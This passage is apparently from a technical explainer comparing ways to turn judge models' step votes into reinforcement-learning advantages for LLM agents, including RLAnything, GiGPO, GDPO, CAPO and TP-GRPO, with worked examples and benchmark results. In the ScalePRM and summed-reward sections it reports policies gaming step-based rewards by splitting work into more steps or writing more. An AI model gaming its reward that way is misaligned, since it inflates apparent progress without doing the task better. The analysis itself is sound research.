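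- **At step 30**, only the four failures remain. The outcomes cancel, and the votes alone determine the advantages.

The slow successful trajectory gets twice as much credit for a step late in its search as the quick successful ones get for any of their steps. The judge can reject the slow trajectory's wasted steps, but if it also rejects the steps of the four failed trajectories, all the rewards fall by the same amount and the slow trajectory's advantage is still +2.

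When only two trajectories remain at a step, standardisation gives one an advantage of +1 and the other −1 whenever their rewards differ, so a one-vote difference has the same effect as a difference in outcome. When only one remains, its reward equals the mean and its advantage is zero. If seven attempts succeed by step 12 and the eighth continues until step 40, the policy learns nothing from the last 28 steps, even if the judge rejects all of them.

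### Consequences that appear later

In RLAnything, a step's reward includes the votes on that step and the final outcome, but not the votes on later steps. Suppose an agent on a desktop computer closes a document without saving it, and the judge approves the step because the screen looks tidy. The agent then spends four steps looking for the lost text, and the judge rejects all four. Those rejections don't reduce the reward for closing the document. Only the final outcome can, and it affects every step of the attempt equally.

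Yao and colleagues note that the standard definition of an advantage uses the total reward from a step onwards, not just the step's own reward. RLAnything combines the two, giving each step full credit for the eventual outcome but counting only the judge's assessment of that step. This keeps mistaken votes on later steps from affecting the rewards of earlier ones, but it also means the judge must recognise a harmful step almost as soon as it happens. The judge is prompted to consider consequences, but the desktop judge predicted outcomes poorly before joint training.

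### Results with a fixed judge

Wang and colleagues first trained policies with the integrated reward while leaving the judge unchanged. For desktop tasks, they used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary software and a script checks the result. The policy and the judge both started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, and training took 240 updates. In ALFWorld, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy trained for 200 updates with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

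| Test | Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, types of task used in training | 230 | 40.4% | 48.3% |
| OSWorld, Chrome and multi-application tasks | 139 | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| ALFWorld, in-domain | 140 | 39.0% | 51.1% |
| ALFWorld, out-of-distribution | 134 | 44.9% | 59.3% |

All the figures are averages over three runs, which seem to be repeated evaluations of one trained policy. If so, they don't show how much the results would vary if training were repeated. Agents could take up to 50 steps on OSWorld and 60 in ALFWorld in these tests, compared with 30 and 40 in training.

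The first OSWorld result probably includes some memorisation. The paper reports 230 training tasks and 230 in-domain test tasks, so they appear to be the same tasks. On the held-out Chrome and multi-application tasks, the gain is 3.7 percentage points, or about five tasks. The ALFWorld evidence is stronger because the gain is larger on out-of-distribution tasks than on familiar ones. Updating the judge during training brought further, smaller improvements in both settings.

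The table compares trained policies with untrained ones, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the votes. Training on outcomes alone would presumably have helped too. Wang and colleagues tested this separately by comparing the integrated reward with outcomes alone, and the integrated reward did better on both OSWorld and ALFWorld. They report this comparison as training curves, without a table of final scores.

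They also trained a policy on votes alone, without the outcomes from OSWorld's checking scripts, and it did better than the one trained on those outcomes. People have to write these scripts, which limits how many tasks a developer can create.

This result is striking because the judge is mediocre at predicting success. The policy could still learn from its votes, possibly because they vary between steps and attempts and so provide a signal even when every attempt in a group has the same outcome. The desktop judge was also much better at recognising good steps than at predicting outcomes. But Wang and colleagues had already optimised this judge using a reward that included the scripts' outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn without direct access to outcomes, but it does not show that a developer could have done without the scripts from the beginning.

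### Results from OpenClaw-RL

OpenClaw-RL also compares integrated and outcome-only rewards, and reports final scores. The comparison used two agents, one that solved mathematics problems by calling tools and one that operated a desktop computer. Each agent made eight attempts per task.

| | Tool-calling agent | Desktop agent |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
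| Judge | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| Votes per step | 1 | 3 |
| Training updates | 250 | 120 |
| Test | AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | OSWorld tasks used in training |
| Integrated reward | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Outcome only | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The integrated reward did better in both cases, but running the judge required extra hardware. The paper doesn't report how many repeated runs these scores are based on. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the tool-calling agent's advantage of 0.06 corresponds to about two of them. The desktop agent's advantage is only 0.02, on tasks it had practised. It is also unclear how the system combined the desktop agent's three votes. The paper's formula averages them, but its list of settings mentions a majority vote, which would suppress the lone dissenting votes that averaging can magnify.

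The tool-calling scores have also changed between versions. The project page *OpenClaw-RL2* reports 0.30 with the integrated reward and 0.17 with outcomes only, a gap more than twice as large as the paper's. The desktop scores are the same in both. The effect has the same direction in both sources, but its size for tool calls evidently depends on details that neither explains.

OpenClaw-RL (Wang et al.) cites RLAnything as evidence that step votes improve on outcomes alone for desktop agents, text games and programming. RLAnything's programming experiments don't support this, because the policy wrote each program in one go and its reward was the share of the dataset's own tests that the program passed, with no votes on individual steps.

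## Other ways to turn step judgments into policy advantages

RLAnything compares each step only with the same-numbered step in other attempts, ignores the votes on later steps, and adds the votes to the outcome before standardising. Other systems may standardise all the steps in a group together, or only those that start from the same situation. They may also let later steps count towards earlier ones, and may keep the step and outcome signals separate until the end.

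An easy version of the cup task shows how much the choices matter. Everything is within reach, the agent has four commands, and the group consists of two attempts with one vote per step:

| Step | Attempt A (succeeds) | Vote | Attempt B (fails) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take the cup | +1 | Take the cup | +1 |
| 2 | Check what it is carrying | −1 | Wash the cup | +1 |
| 3 | Wash the cup | +1 | Put the cup in the fridge | −1 |
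| 4 | Put the cup on the shelf | +1 | Shut the fridge | −1 |

Using only outcomes, GRPO gives every step in A an advantage of +1 and gives every step in B −1. RLAnything's rule gives +1, 0, +1, +1 in A and −1, 0, −1, −1 in B. The vote cancels the outcome at step 2 in both attempts, so the pointless check and the useful washing get the same advantage.

### Pooling all steps and counting later ones

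DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, also had a version for step rewards. He, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Good Learners Think Their Thinking*, set out its two stages. The first standardises the rewards of all steps in all outputs together, and the second adds them up from each step to the end:

$$\hat r_{i,j} = \frac{r_{i,j} - m}{d}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \sum_{k \ge j} \hat r_{i,k}.$$

Here $r_{i,j}$ is the reward of step $j$ in output $i$, and $m$ and $d$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards over every step in the group.

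The eight votes in the example have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.97, so each +1 becomes +0.77 and each −1 becomes −1.29. The sums are:

| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| RLAnything | +1, 0, +1, +1 | −1, 0, −1, −1 |
| GRPO with step rewards | +1.03, +0.26, +1.55, +0.77 | −1.03, −1.81, −2.58, −1.29 |

The last row uses no outcome reward, but every step in the failed attempt still has a negative advantage because the two bad steps at the end lower the advantages of all the steps before them. This helps when a judge overlooks a mistake at first. In the earlier example of the unsaved document, the four later rejections would count against the step that closed it, unlike in RLAnything.

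But the sum also penalizes harmless steps and rewards useless ones. Washing the cup in attempt B gets −1.81 although the judge approved it, and the pointless check in attempt A gets a small positive advantage. A mistaken vote also affects more steps, since it changes the advantage of every earlier step in the attempt.

### Comparing actions from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* describes GiGPO, which compares actions that agents took from an identical state, whatever the step number. GiGPO first gives each trajectory an ordinary GRPO advantage $A^E$ based on its total reward. It then gives each step $t$ a discounted return,

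$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$ and $\gamma$, at most 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Standardising these returns among all steps from the same state gives a second advantage $A^S$. The final advantage is $A^E + \omega A^S$, with a weight $\omega$ of 1 in the experiments.

In the example, checking what it is carrying leaves the agent where it was. The state "holding a dirty cup" therefore occurs three times, at steps 2 and 3 of attempt A and at step 2 of attempt B. With a reward of 1 for success and $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are 0.81 for the check, 0.90 for the washing in A and 0 for the washing in B. Standardised, they are +0.59, +0.82 and −1.41. Adding the trajectory's own ±1 gives these totals:

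| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | +2.00, +1.59, +1.82, +2.00 | −2.00, −2.41, −2.00, −1.00 |

In attempt A, washing gets a higher advantage than checking because it happened closer to the success. In attempt B, washing gets the lowest advantage of all. Matching the states removes differences in the starting situation, but the returns still depend on what the agent did afterwards. Only averaging over more attempts, or using a judge that recognises good washing, can correct for that. GiGPO's formula could include step rewards from a judge, but the experiments didn't use one.

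A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with GiGPO succeeded on 90.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% when trained with GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiGPO reached 72.8%, or 75.2% without dividing by the standard deviation, compared with 66.1% for GRPO. These figures are averages over three training runs with groups of eight trajectories. Comparing states added about half a second to each six-minute iteration.

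GiGPO's ALFWorld score is also far above the 51.1% and 59.3% that RLAnything's policy reached with a fixed judge. The two studies are hard to compare, because they used different prompts and step limits, and GiGPO's untrained policy started from 14.8% while RLAnything's started from about 40%. Still, good results in ALFWorld evidently don't require a judge. Over 65% of the states there recurred during training. If no state recurs, $A^S$ is always zero and GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO.

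Ordinary GRPO already makes some comparisons of this kind. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that outcome rewards alone produce step-level credit when the outputs in a group begin with the same text. In the example, if both agents write the same words when they take the cup, the +1 from attempt A and the −1 from attempt B cancel, so only the steps after the attempts diverge receive credit. The paper finds that shared beginnings are common enough in practice to question whether costly process reward models are needed.

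### Rewarding progress

Setlur and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a process reward should measure progress, meaning the change in the chance of eventual success:

$$r_t = Q_t - Q_{t-1},$$

where $Q_t$ is the chance of success after step $t$. StepWiser's effective-reward labels build on this idea.

Suppose the chance of success in the cup task is 0.5 at the start, 0.6 with the cup in hand and 0.8 once the cup is clean. Putting the clean cup in the fridge lowers it to 0.3. The progress rewards are then:

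| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of each step | +0.1, 0, +0.2, +0.2 | +0.1, +0.2, −0.5, −0.3 |
| Progress summed to the end | +0.5, +0.4, +0.4, +0.2 | −0.5, −0.6, −0.8, −0.3 |

In the first row, washing earns +0.2 in both attempts and the pointless check earns nothing, so the same action from the same state gets the same credit whatever happens later. The second row sums these credits from each step onward, so the intermediate chances cancel and leave the final outcome minus the chance before the step. This is the outcome reward with a separate baseline for each state. It is less noisy than GRPO's outcome advantage, but it again penalizes the washing in attempt B for the later mistake with the fridge.

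The chances are hard to estimate. With 64 continuations per estimate, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of about 0.09, almost as large as the progress from taking the cup. A judge could guess the chances instead, but RLAnything's judges were poor at predicting outcomes before joint training.

### Four formulas with the same judge

These schemes come from different experiments, so we can't tell from their scores which formula is best. *ScalePRM* makes a fairer comparison by changing only the formula and keeping the policy, problems and judge the same. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote 16 solutions to each problem. The judge wrote reasoning and a verdict for each step, then a final verdict $y$ of 1 or 0 on the solution.

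The simplest formula uses $y$ as the reward and ignores the step verdicts. Every token in the solution gets the same advantage, $A_y$, which is the standardised value of $y$.

A second formula mixes in the share of steps that the judge approved. With $k$ approved steps out of $n$, the reward is

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

and again every token gets the same advantage. In the cup example, attempt A would earn 0.9 and attempt B 0.2. These standardise to +1 and −1, the same as with the verdict alone. The step share would change the advantages if both attempts had the same verdict but different shares of approved steps, or if the group were larger.

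The third, called selective advantage, gives a step its solution's advantage $A_y$ if $A_y$ is positive and the judge approved the step, or if $A_y$ is negative and the judge rejected the step. All other steps get an advantage of zero.

The last formula, global step rewards, comes from RL Tango. It gives each step $+1/n$ or $-1/n$, standardises these rewards over all steps in the group and sums them from each step onward, as in GRPO's process version. The result $A_{\text{step}}$ is then mixed with the verdict's advantage:

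$$0.8\,A_y + 0.2\,A_{\text{step}}.$$

The table applies the formulas to the cup task, assuming the judge's final verdicts match the outcomes. The accuracy figures are averages over the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

| Formula | Attempt A | Attempt B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final verdict only | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 41.13% |
| Step average mixed in | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | Lowest of the four |
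| Selective advantage | +1, 0, +1, +1 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 44.0% |
| Global step rewards | +1.01, +0.85, +1.11, +0.95 | −1.01, −1.16, −1.32, −1.06 | 41.19% |

Training on the known correct answers, with no judge, reached 38% on the same benchmarks, and the policy started at 29.67%.

Global step rewards change the advantages only slightly, so it makes sense that they did about as well as the final verdict alone. The step average did worst because policies learned to split their work into more steps. Selective advantage never rewards a step that the judge rejected or penalises one that it approved. It also gives no signal when every solution in a group gets the same verdict, so its lead must come from assigning credit better within solutions rather than from making unanimous groups useful.

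Selective advantage's lead is uncertain because it is equivalent to solving fewer than three more problems. Each AIME competition has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises the three-benchmark average by 1.1 points.

The judge's advantage over correct answers has broader support. With the final verdict as the only reward, the policy averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks with one solution per problem, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. Averaging over 16 solutions per problem gives 45.2% and 41.4%, so the gap doesn't depend on using a single solution. A judge can plausibly beat an answer key because it can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty steps. Some of the larger models' knowledge may also have reached the policy, since this judge had 14 billion parameters and learned from a 32-billion-parameter model's verdicts.

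The judge mattered more than the formula. When the judge gave step verdicts without written reasoning, the verdict-only formula scored 34.0% on the three benchmarks, 7 points lower than with reasoning.

### Standardising the signals separately

RLAnything and the step-average formula both add different signals and then standardise the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase information. Suppose a response can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the totals in a group of two are 0 and 1, standardisation gives −1 and +1. It gives the same values if the totals are 0 and 2, even though the better response then earned both points.

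GDPO standardises each of the $n$ rewards within the group first and adds the results afterwards:

$$A = w_1 \frac{r_1 - m_1}{d_1} + \dots + w_n \frac{r_n - m_n}{d_n}.$$

The weights $w$ set the importance of each reward. Finally, standardising the advantages over the whole training batch stops them from growing with the number of rewards. Before this standardisation, the two groups have advantages of ±1 and ±2.

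In five runs of training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call tools, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and GRPO 30.2%. The output format was correct 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also keeps the two groups apart, but the model trained that way never learned the format in this experiment. In mathematics, where the second reward was for staying under 4,000 tokens, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% on AIME with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. The untrained model scored 29.8%, so GDPO mainly avoided the accuracy loss that GRPO had when also rewarded for brevity.

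None of these rewards came from a judge's step votes. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCALIB*, also point out that GDPO still gives every token of a response the same advantage. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) carries the idea over to steps, for agents that operate graphical interfaces. It standardises outcomes across trajectories and process rewards across all steps in the group, then adds the two. With equal weights, the cup example becomes:

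| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate standardisation | +1.77, −0.29, +1.77, +1.77 | −0.23, −0.23, −2.29, −2.29 |

The pointless check now has a negative advantage even though the attempt succeeded, and the negative advantage of the washing in the failed attempt is now much closer to zero.

Separate standardisation can also reduce the effect of a mistaken vote when every attempt succeeds, but increase it when only some do. Under RLAnything's rule, one wrong vote among equally good steps from four successful attempts produced an advantage of −1.73, however small the weight on the votes. With separate standardisation, a weight of 1/4 would reduce this to −0.43 before any adjustment over the batch. Now suppose two of four attempts succeed, all four steps are good, and one of the judge's three votes on a successful attempt's step is wrong. RLAnything gives that step +0.58.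 Separate standardisation with equal weights gives it 1 − 1.73 = −0.73, because standardising the votes on their own magnifies a small disagreement.

### Letting the outcome decide first

Lowering a reward's weight doesn't always stop an easy reward from dominating a hard one. In GDPO's mathematics experiments, halving the weight on the brevity reward barely changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%.

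Several systems adjust a judge's score according to whether the final answer is correct. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives a process reward only when the answer is correct, so a fluent wrong answer gets none. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps process scores for wrong answers but subtracts their mean, so a wrong answer gets a positive process reward only if it scores above the average for wrong answers.

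Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, combine this restriction with separate standardisation. Their judge scores the reasoning in a whole solution as 0, 0.5 or 1. They standardise outcomes over the whole group, standardise the judge's scores only among the correct answers, and add the two results.

Suppose a group has two correct answers, which the judge scores 1 and 0.5, and two wrong ones. PAPO gives the four answers advantages of +2, 0, −1 and −1. Multiplying the outcome by the judge's score and standardising the product would give +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, which separates the two correct answers much less.

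With PAPO, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 51.3% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The best scores were 46.3% with outcomes only and 46.7% with the product. Tan and colleagues attribute PAPO's lead partly to the signal it gets from groups where every answer is correct, since outcome-only training got no signal from 69% of its samples by the end. But in such groups the product equals the judge's score, so it produces the same advantages as PAPO. PAPO's lead over the product must therefore come from groups with mixed outcomes.

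### Three faults of pooled step rewards

In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) identify three problems with adding step rewards to GRPO. They call the first "channel contamination". If process, outcome and format rewards share one mean and standard deviation, a large spread in one shrinks the influence of the others. To fix this, they standardise each reward separately within the group, much as GDPO does.

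The second problem is that the units that get scores don't always match the decisions that deserve credit. One decision in a proof may take three short steps, and a long step may contain two decisions. The method merges neighbouring stretches with similar scores into one chunk and gives all of it the same credit.

The third problem comes from summing rewards to the end of the output. In the cup example, each extra step that the judge approves adds 0.77 to the advantage of every step before it, so a policy can gain by writing more. When extra steps tend to score below average, the policy gains by stopping early and explores less. The remedy is to use an average instead of a sum. Dividing each sum in GRPO's process version by the number of steps it covers gives attempt A +0.26, +0.09, +0.77 and +0.77, and removes the reward for length alone.

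With all three changes, accuracy improved over GRPO on both mathematics and questions that require combining several facts. The step signal came from a learned process reward model for mathematics and from a comparison with another model's token probabilities for the multi-fact questions.

### Marking wrong steps in one pass

In *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the judge reads a complete solution and lists the numbers of the wrong steps. This avoids a separate call for each step, and the method also avoids summing step rewards. The judge critiques each solution four times. Under the majority rule, a step counts as wrong if at least two of the four critiques mark it, while the stricter rule requires all four.

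Each token then gets the reward

$$R = 2c - e,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and $e$ is 1 if the token belongs to a wrong step. CAPO standardises these rewards over all tokens in the group and doesn't add up later ones. If all steps in the cup example are equally long, the result is:

| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|
| CAPO | +1.13, +0.31, +1.13, +1.13 | −0.51, −0.51, −1.33, −1.33 |

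Because the outcome has a weight of 2, a wrong step in a correct solution (+1) still scores higher than a sound step in an incorrect one (0). With equal weights, the two would tie. Xie and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by varying the penalty for wrong steps. The policy's average score on three mathematics tests was 30.2% with a penalty of 1, 29.5% with a penalty of 2 and 26.2% with a penalty of 5.

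CAPO's averages on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with GRPO on outcomes alone, were:

| Policy | GRPO | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, majority of four | CAPO, all four agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 13.4% | 13.9% | 13.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.8% | 29.9% | 30.1% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 21.6% | 20.6% | 23.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 34.4% | 34.8% | 33.7% |

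Voting with either rule beat GRPO for all four policies, though neither rule was consistently better. The largest gain, for the 7-billion-parameter policy, is less impressive because GRPO was a weak baseline there. It had not raised the policy's score above the 31.3% measured before reinforcement learning. The judges were also untrained models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, at least ten times the size of the policies.

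### Rewarding whole thoughts

TP-GRPO, designed by He and colleagues, is for models that write a long train of thought followed by a short answer. Such a model often tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again. The judge can use this pattern, which is easier than checking the mathematics. In a correct solution, it looks for places where the model flags an error, finds the step that caused it and marks the wrong steps in between. In an incorrect solution, it looks for the steps that reappear in the final answer, because those must contain the error, while abandoned attempts may have been sound.

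Neighbouring steps with the same label form one thought, and only the end of a thought gets a reward. Splitting a good thought into more steps therefore earns nothing extra. If $\hat r$ is the solution's standardised outcome, the rewards sum to these advantages:

| Solution | Thought | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | $\hat r$ |
| Correct | Wrong | $\hat r - \alpha p$ |
| Incorrect | Used in the answer | $\hat r$ |
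| Incorrect | Not used in the answer | 0 |

Here $p$ is the share of correct solutions in the group and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The sum doesn't grow with length because the positive and negative rewards of alternating thoughts cancel. The penalty for wrong thoughts is small on hard problems, where trial and error is useful, and largest on problems the policy always solves.

The cup task has no written answer to match, but the fridge steps can stand in for the approach that the agent ended up using. With $\alpha = 1$, TP-GRPO would give +1, +0.5, +1, +1 in attempt A and 0, 0, −1, −1 in attempt B. This is almost the same as *ScalePRM*'s selective advantage, the best of its four formulas, except that TP-GRPO reduces the reward for a wrong step in a successful attempt instead of removing it.

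On five mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 48.1% to 50.1% after training on 700 problems, while outcome-only GRPO reached 49.6% after 4,250. A 7-billion-parameter policy's score rose from 63.8% to 67.2% with 1,070 problems, while GRPO reached 65.3% with about 2,000. The method seems to reduce the number of training problems needed more than it raises the final score, at least for the smaller policy.

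The saving is smaller than it looks from these counts. He and colleagues discarded solutions that received no process reward, so the policy generated more solutions than it trained on, and judging each one took several calls. They also chose the smaller policy's final version partly by its results on the test benchmarks.

A weaker judge worked almost as well. The smaller policy averaged 51.6% on four benchmarks with Qwen3-32B as the judge and 51.3% with the 4-billion-parameter version. This fits the claim that spotting an admitted mistake takes less skill than solving the problem. A later version of the paper, *Smarter Not Harder*, keeps this design and presents as its main idea that the judge needs little skill.

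## Training the judge on the policy's own trajectories

A judge trained only before the policy starts training can become outdated as the policy changes. RLAnything, by Wang and colleagues, therefore keeps training the judge alongside the policy. It reuses the votes that have already rewarded the policy, so it needs no step labels or extra judgments. The only outside information is the automatic check of each attempt's outcome.

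### The reward for a judgment

RLAnything gives each policy step a reward $R$, which is the attempt's outcome plus $\lambda$ times the mean vote on that step. A judgment with vote $v_j$ gets the reward $R v_j$, so the judge is rewarded for approving the step when $R$ is positive and for rejecting it when $R$ is negative. The system standardises these rewards across the judgments of the same step and uses the results as advantages to train the reasoning the judge wrote in each judgment.

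Suppose the judge votes +1, +1 and −1 on washing the cup, and $\lambda$ is 1. The mean vote is 1/3, so $R$ is 4/3 if the attempt succeeds and −2/3 if it fails.

| Vote | Reward after success | Advantage | Reward after failure | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +4/3 | +0.71 | −2/3 | −0.71 |
| +1 | +4/3 | +0.71 | −2/3 | −0.71 |
| −1 | −4/3 | −1.41 | +2/3 | +1.41 |

After a success, training makes the two approving judgments more likely and the rejection less likely. After a failure it does the opposite, even if the agent washed the cup equally well both times.

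The three judgments are directly comparable because they are responses to the same prompt, whereas the policy's advantages come from comparing steps that agents took in different situations.

### Only the sign of the step reward matters

In the example, $R$ is twice as large after success as after failure, but the advantages are the same size. This follows from the published formulas for any set of votes. If the votes have mean $\bar v$ and standard deviation $s$, the rewards $R v_j$ have mean $R\bar v$ and standard deviation $|R|s$. The advantage is therefore

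$$A_j = \frac{R v_j - R\bar v}{|R|\,s} = \operatorname{sign}(R)\,\frac{v_j - \bar v}{s}.$$

The size of $R$ cancels because it is the same for every judgment of the step. Under Wang and colleagues' formulas, every step with a nonzero $R$ therefore counts equally. But they describe values of $R$ near zero as a sign of uncertainty about the step, which suggests that such steps should count for less.

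If all the votes on a step agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the step. This is a serious limitation when the judge is confidently wrong. Suppose the judge mistakenly thinks an agent must turn on the tap before washing a cup. If all three votes reject the washing step and the attempt succeeds anyway, the judge still gets no training signal to correct its mistake.

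Unanimous votes are also common. If the judge approves a certain kind of step 90% of the time and its votes are independent, the three votes differ on 27% of such steps. At 98%, they differ on 6%. Repeated samples from one model are typically correlated, which makes the votes differ even less often. The judge therefore gets less training signal as it becomes more consistent, whether or not it becomes more accurate.

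When three votes differ, their mean is 1/3 or −1/3, so $R$ is the outcome plus or minus $\lambda/3$. If $\lambda$ is below 3, the outcome determines the sign of $R$. At $\lambda = 4$ the mean vote contributes 4/3, more than the outcome's 1, so the majority vote determines the sign, and the judge is trained to agree with its own majority whatever the outcome. With more votes, the threshold of 3 falls towards 1, but if $\lambda$ is 1 or less, the outcome always determines the sign.

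### The experiment with three weights

Wang and colleagues tested the judge's $\lambda$ in ALFWorld over 100 training updates, keeping $\lambda$ at 1 in the policy's reward. Before training, the judge agreed with a stronger model's step labels 47.0% of the time (process accuracy) and correctly predicted success or failure 59.6% of the time (outcome accuracy).

| $\lambda$ in the judge's reward | What sets the sign | Process accuracy | Outcome accuracy |
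|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Outcome | 51.8% | 62.5% |
| 1 | Outcome | 55.5% | 62.4% |
| 4 | Majority vote | 57.4% | 60.2% |

The results at $\lambda = 4$ fit the algebra. Outcomes had no influence on the judge's advantages, and the judge barely improved at predicting them. Its process accuracy rose even though it agreed with the labels less than half the time, which is possible because a majority vote can be right more often than a single vote. For example, if the judge is right 65% of the time on three fifths of the steps and 20% of the time on the rest, its average accuracy is 47%. Training it to follow its majority would move its accuracy towards 60%, the share of steps on which it is usually right.

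The difference between weights of 1/4 and 1 is harder to explain. The outcome sets the sign at both, so identical votes give identical advantages. Yet process accuracy differs by 3.7 points, while outcome accuracy is practically the same.

One possible explanation is chance, although each figure averages the last three evaluations, each of which was an average over three runs. Another is that the software differs from the formulas. The more detailed algorithm in the paper's appendix specifies the same standardisation. The instructions in Gen-Verse's *Open-AgentRL*, the repository for RLAnything's training code and trained models, cover how to set up and launch training but don't describe the standardisation.

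The two weights would have different effects if the software subtracted the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, because the size of $R$ would then matter. At $\lambda = 1$, steps where the majority agreed with the outcome would count twice as much as steps where it disagreed (4/3 against 2/3). At $\lambda = 1/4$, they would count only 18% more. The judge would therefore be somewhat closer to learning from its own majority at 1 than at 1/4, which is consistent with the higher process accuracy. This is a conjecture that nothing in the paper confirms.

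### A step judge trained to predict success

With the default weight of 1, the attempt's outcome is the label for every step on which the judge's votes differ. That label is often wrong for the individual step. Suppose an agent opens the fridge for no reason in an attempt that later succeeds, and the judge votes +1, −1 and −1. The +1 vote gets an advantage of +1.41, and the two −1 votes get −0.71 each, even though they were the sensible ones.

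Over many attempts, the errors partly cancel. Suppose a single parameter controls how likely the judge is to approve a certain kind of step. Each set of three votes that are not all the same then moves that parameter by the same amount, up if the attempt succeeded and down if it failed. The judge therefore learns to approve that kind of step if attempts containing it succeed more than half the time, and to reject it otherwise.

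This trains the judge to predict success, which is useful but differs from judging steps. In the earlier example, success followed a pointless command at the sink 85% of the time and a sensible search command only 15% of the time. Training would push the judge to approve the pointless command and reject the sensible one. The judge would then do less to correct the policy's unfair comparison between agents at the sink and agents still searching.

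Process accuracy nevertheless rose in the experiments. A real judge has far more than one parameter, and the update reinforces whole lines of reasoning. Learning to read the history carefully, for example, could improve both kinds of accuracy. The prompt also still includes the instruction to judge whether the step itself makes sense.

### Very easy and very hard tasks

If nearly every attempt at a task fails, then nearly every outcome label is negative, and the judge can do well by rejecting everything. Wang and colleagues formalise this in Theorem 2, which concerns the judge's average reward before standardisation. As in Theorem 1, $p_+$ is the rate of +1 votes on steps from successful attempts and $p_-$ the rate of −1 votes on steps from failures. If these rates are the same for every step and $P$ is the policy's success rate on a task, the theorem simplifies to an average reward of

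$$4\big[P\,w_+\,p_+ + (1-P)\,w_-\,p_-\big] + C,$$

where $w_+$ and $w_-$ are the two rates before the update and $C$ does not depend on the new judge. Theorem 1 calls for a high sum $p_+ + p_-$, with both parts counting equally. But if the policy succeeds one time in twenty and $w_+$ equals $w_-$, rejecting failures counts 19 times as much as approving successes. On a task the policy almost always solves, the imbalance is reversed. (The appendix's proof gives the limit for hard tasks the wrong way round, but its definitions support the theorem as stated.) Standardisation removes the factors $w_+$ and $w_-$ but can't supply the missing successes.

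RLAnything deals with this by rewriting tasks. When the policy's success rate on a task is above 80% or below 20%, a small language model uses a summary of the judge's criticisms to write a harder or easier version. The system keeps a harder version only if the policy does worse on it but still succeeds more than 20% of the time. It keeps an easier one only if the policy does better but stays below 80%. In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to clean a potato and put it in the microwave. The house had more cups than potatoes, so replacing the potato with a cup raised the success rate from one in eight attempts to four in eight. In another task, asking for a credit card instead of a remote control lowered the rate from eight in eight to two in eight.

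Desktop tasks are harder to rewrite because a changed goal needs a new checking script. The researchers prepared variants of 47 of the 230 training tasks by hand. Apart from using these variants, the language model could only add or remove hints. To check that the new tasks were solvable, the researchers had a stronger model attempt each one 16 times. It succeeded at least once on 96.0% of the accepted desktop tasks and 96.7% of the accepted ALFWorld tasks.

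The detailed algorithm in the appendix adds a simpler safeguard by updating the judge only on tasks where the policy succeeds in 20% to 80% of its attempts, which means two to six successes in eight attempts. The policy trains on the other tasks too.

### What joint training added

Wang and colleagues added the two components one at a time, first updating the judge and then also adapting the tasks:

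| | Fixed judge | Judge updated | Judge updated, tasks adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OSWorld** | | | |
| Judge, process accuracy | 86.0% | 88.7% | 91.3% |
| Judge, outcome accuracy | 55.2% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Policy, familiar tasks | 48.3% | 49.6% | 52.1% |
| Policy, held-out types of task | 19.8% | 20.0% | 21.3% |
| **ALFWorld** | | | |
| Judge, process accuracy | 47.0% | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| Judge, outcome accuracy | 59.6% | 61.1% | 62.5% |
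| Policy, in-domain | 51.1% | 55.6% | 60.2% |
| Policy, out-of-distribution | 59.3% | 61.8% | 63.6% |

The judges improved on every measure, but the ALFWorld judge remains weak. After full training, it matches 56.4% of the binary labels, compared with 50% for random guessing. The desktop judge's outcome accuracy is also not far above chance.

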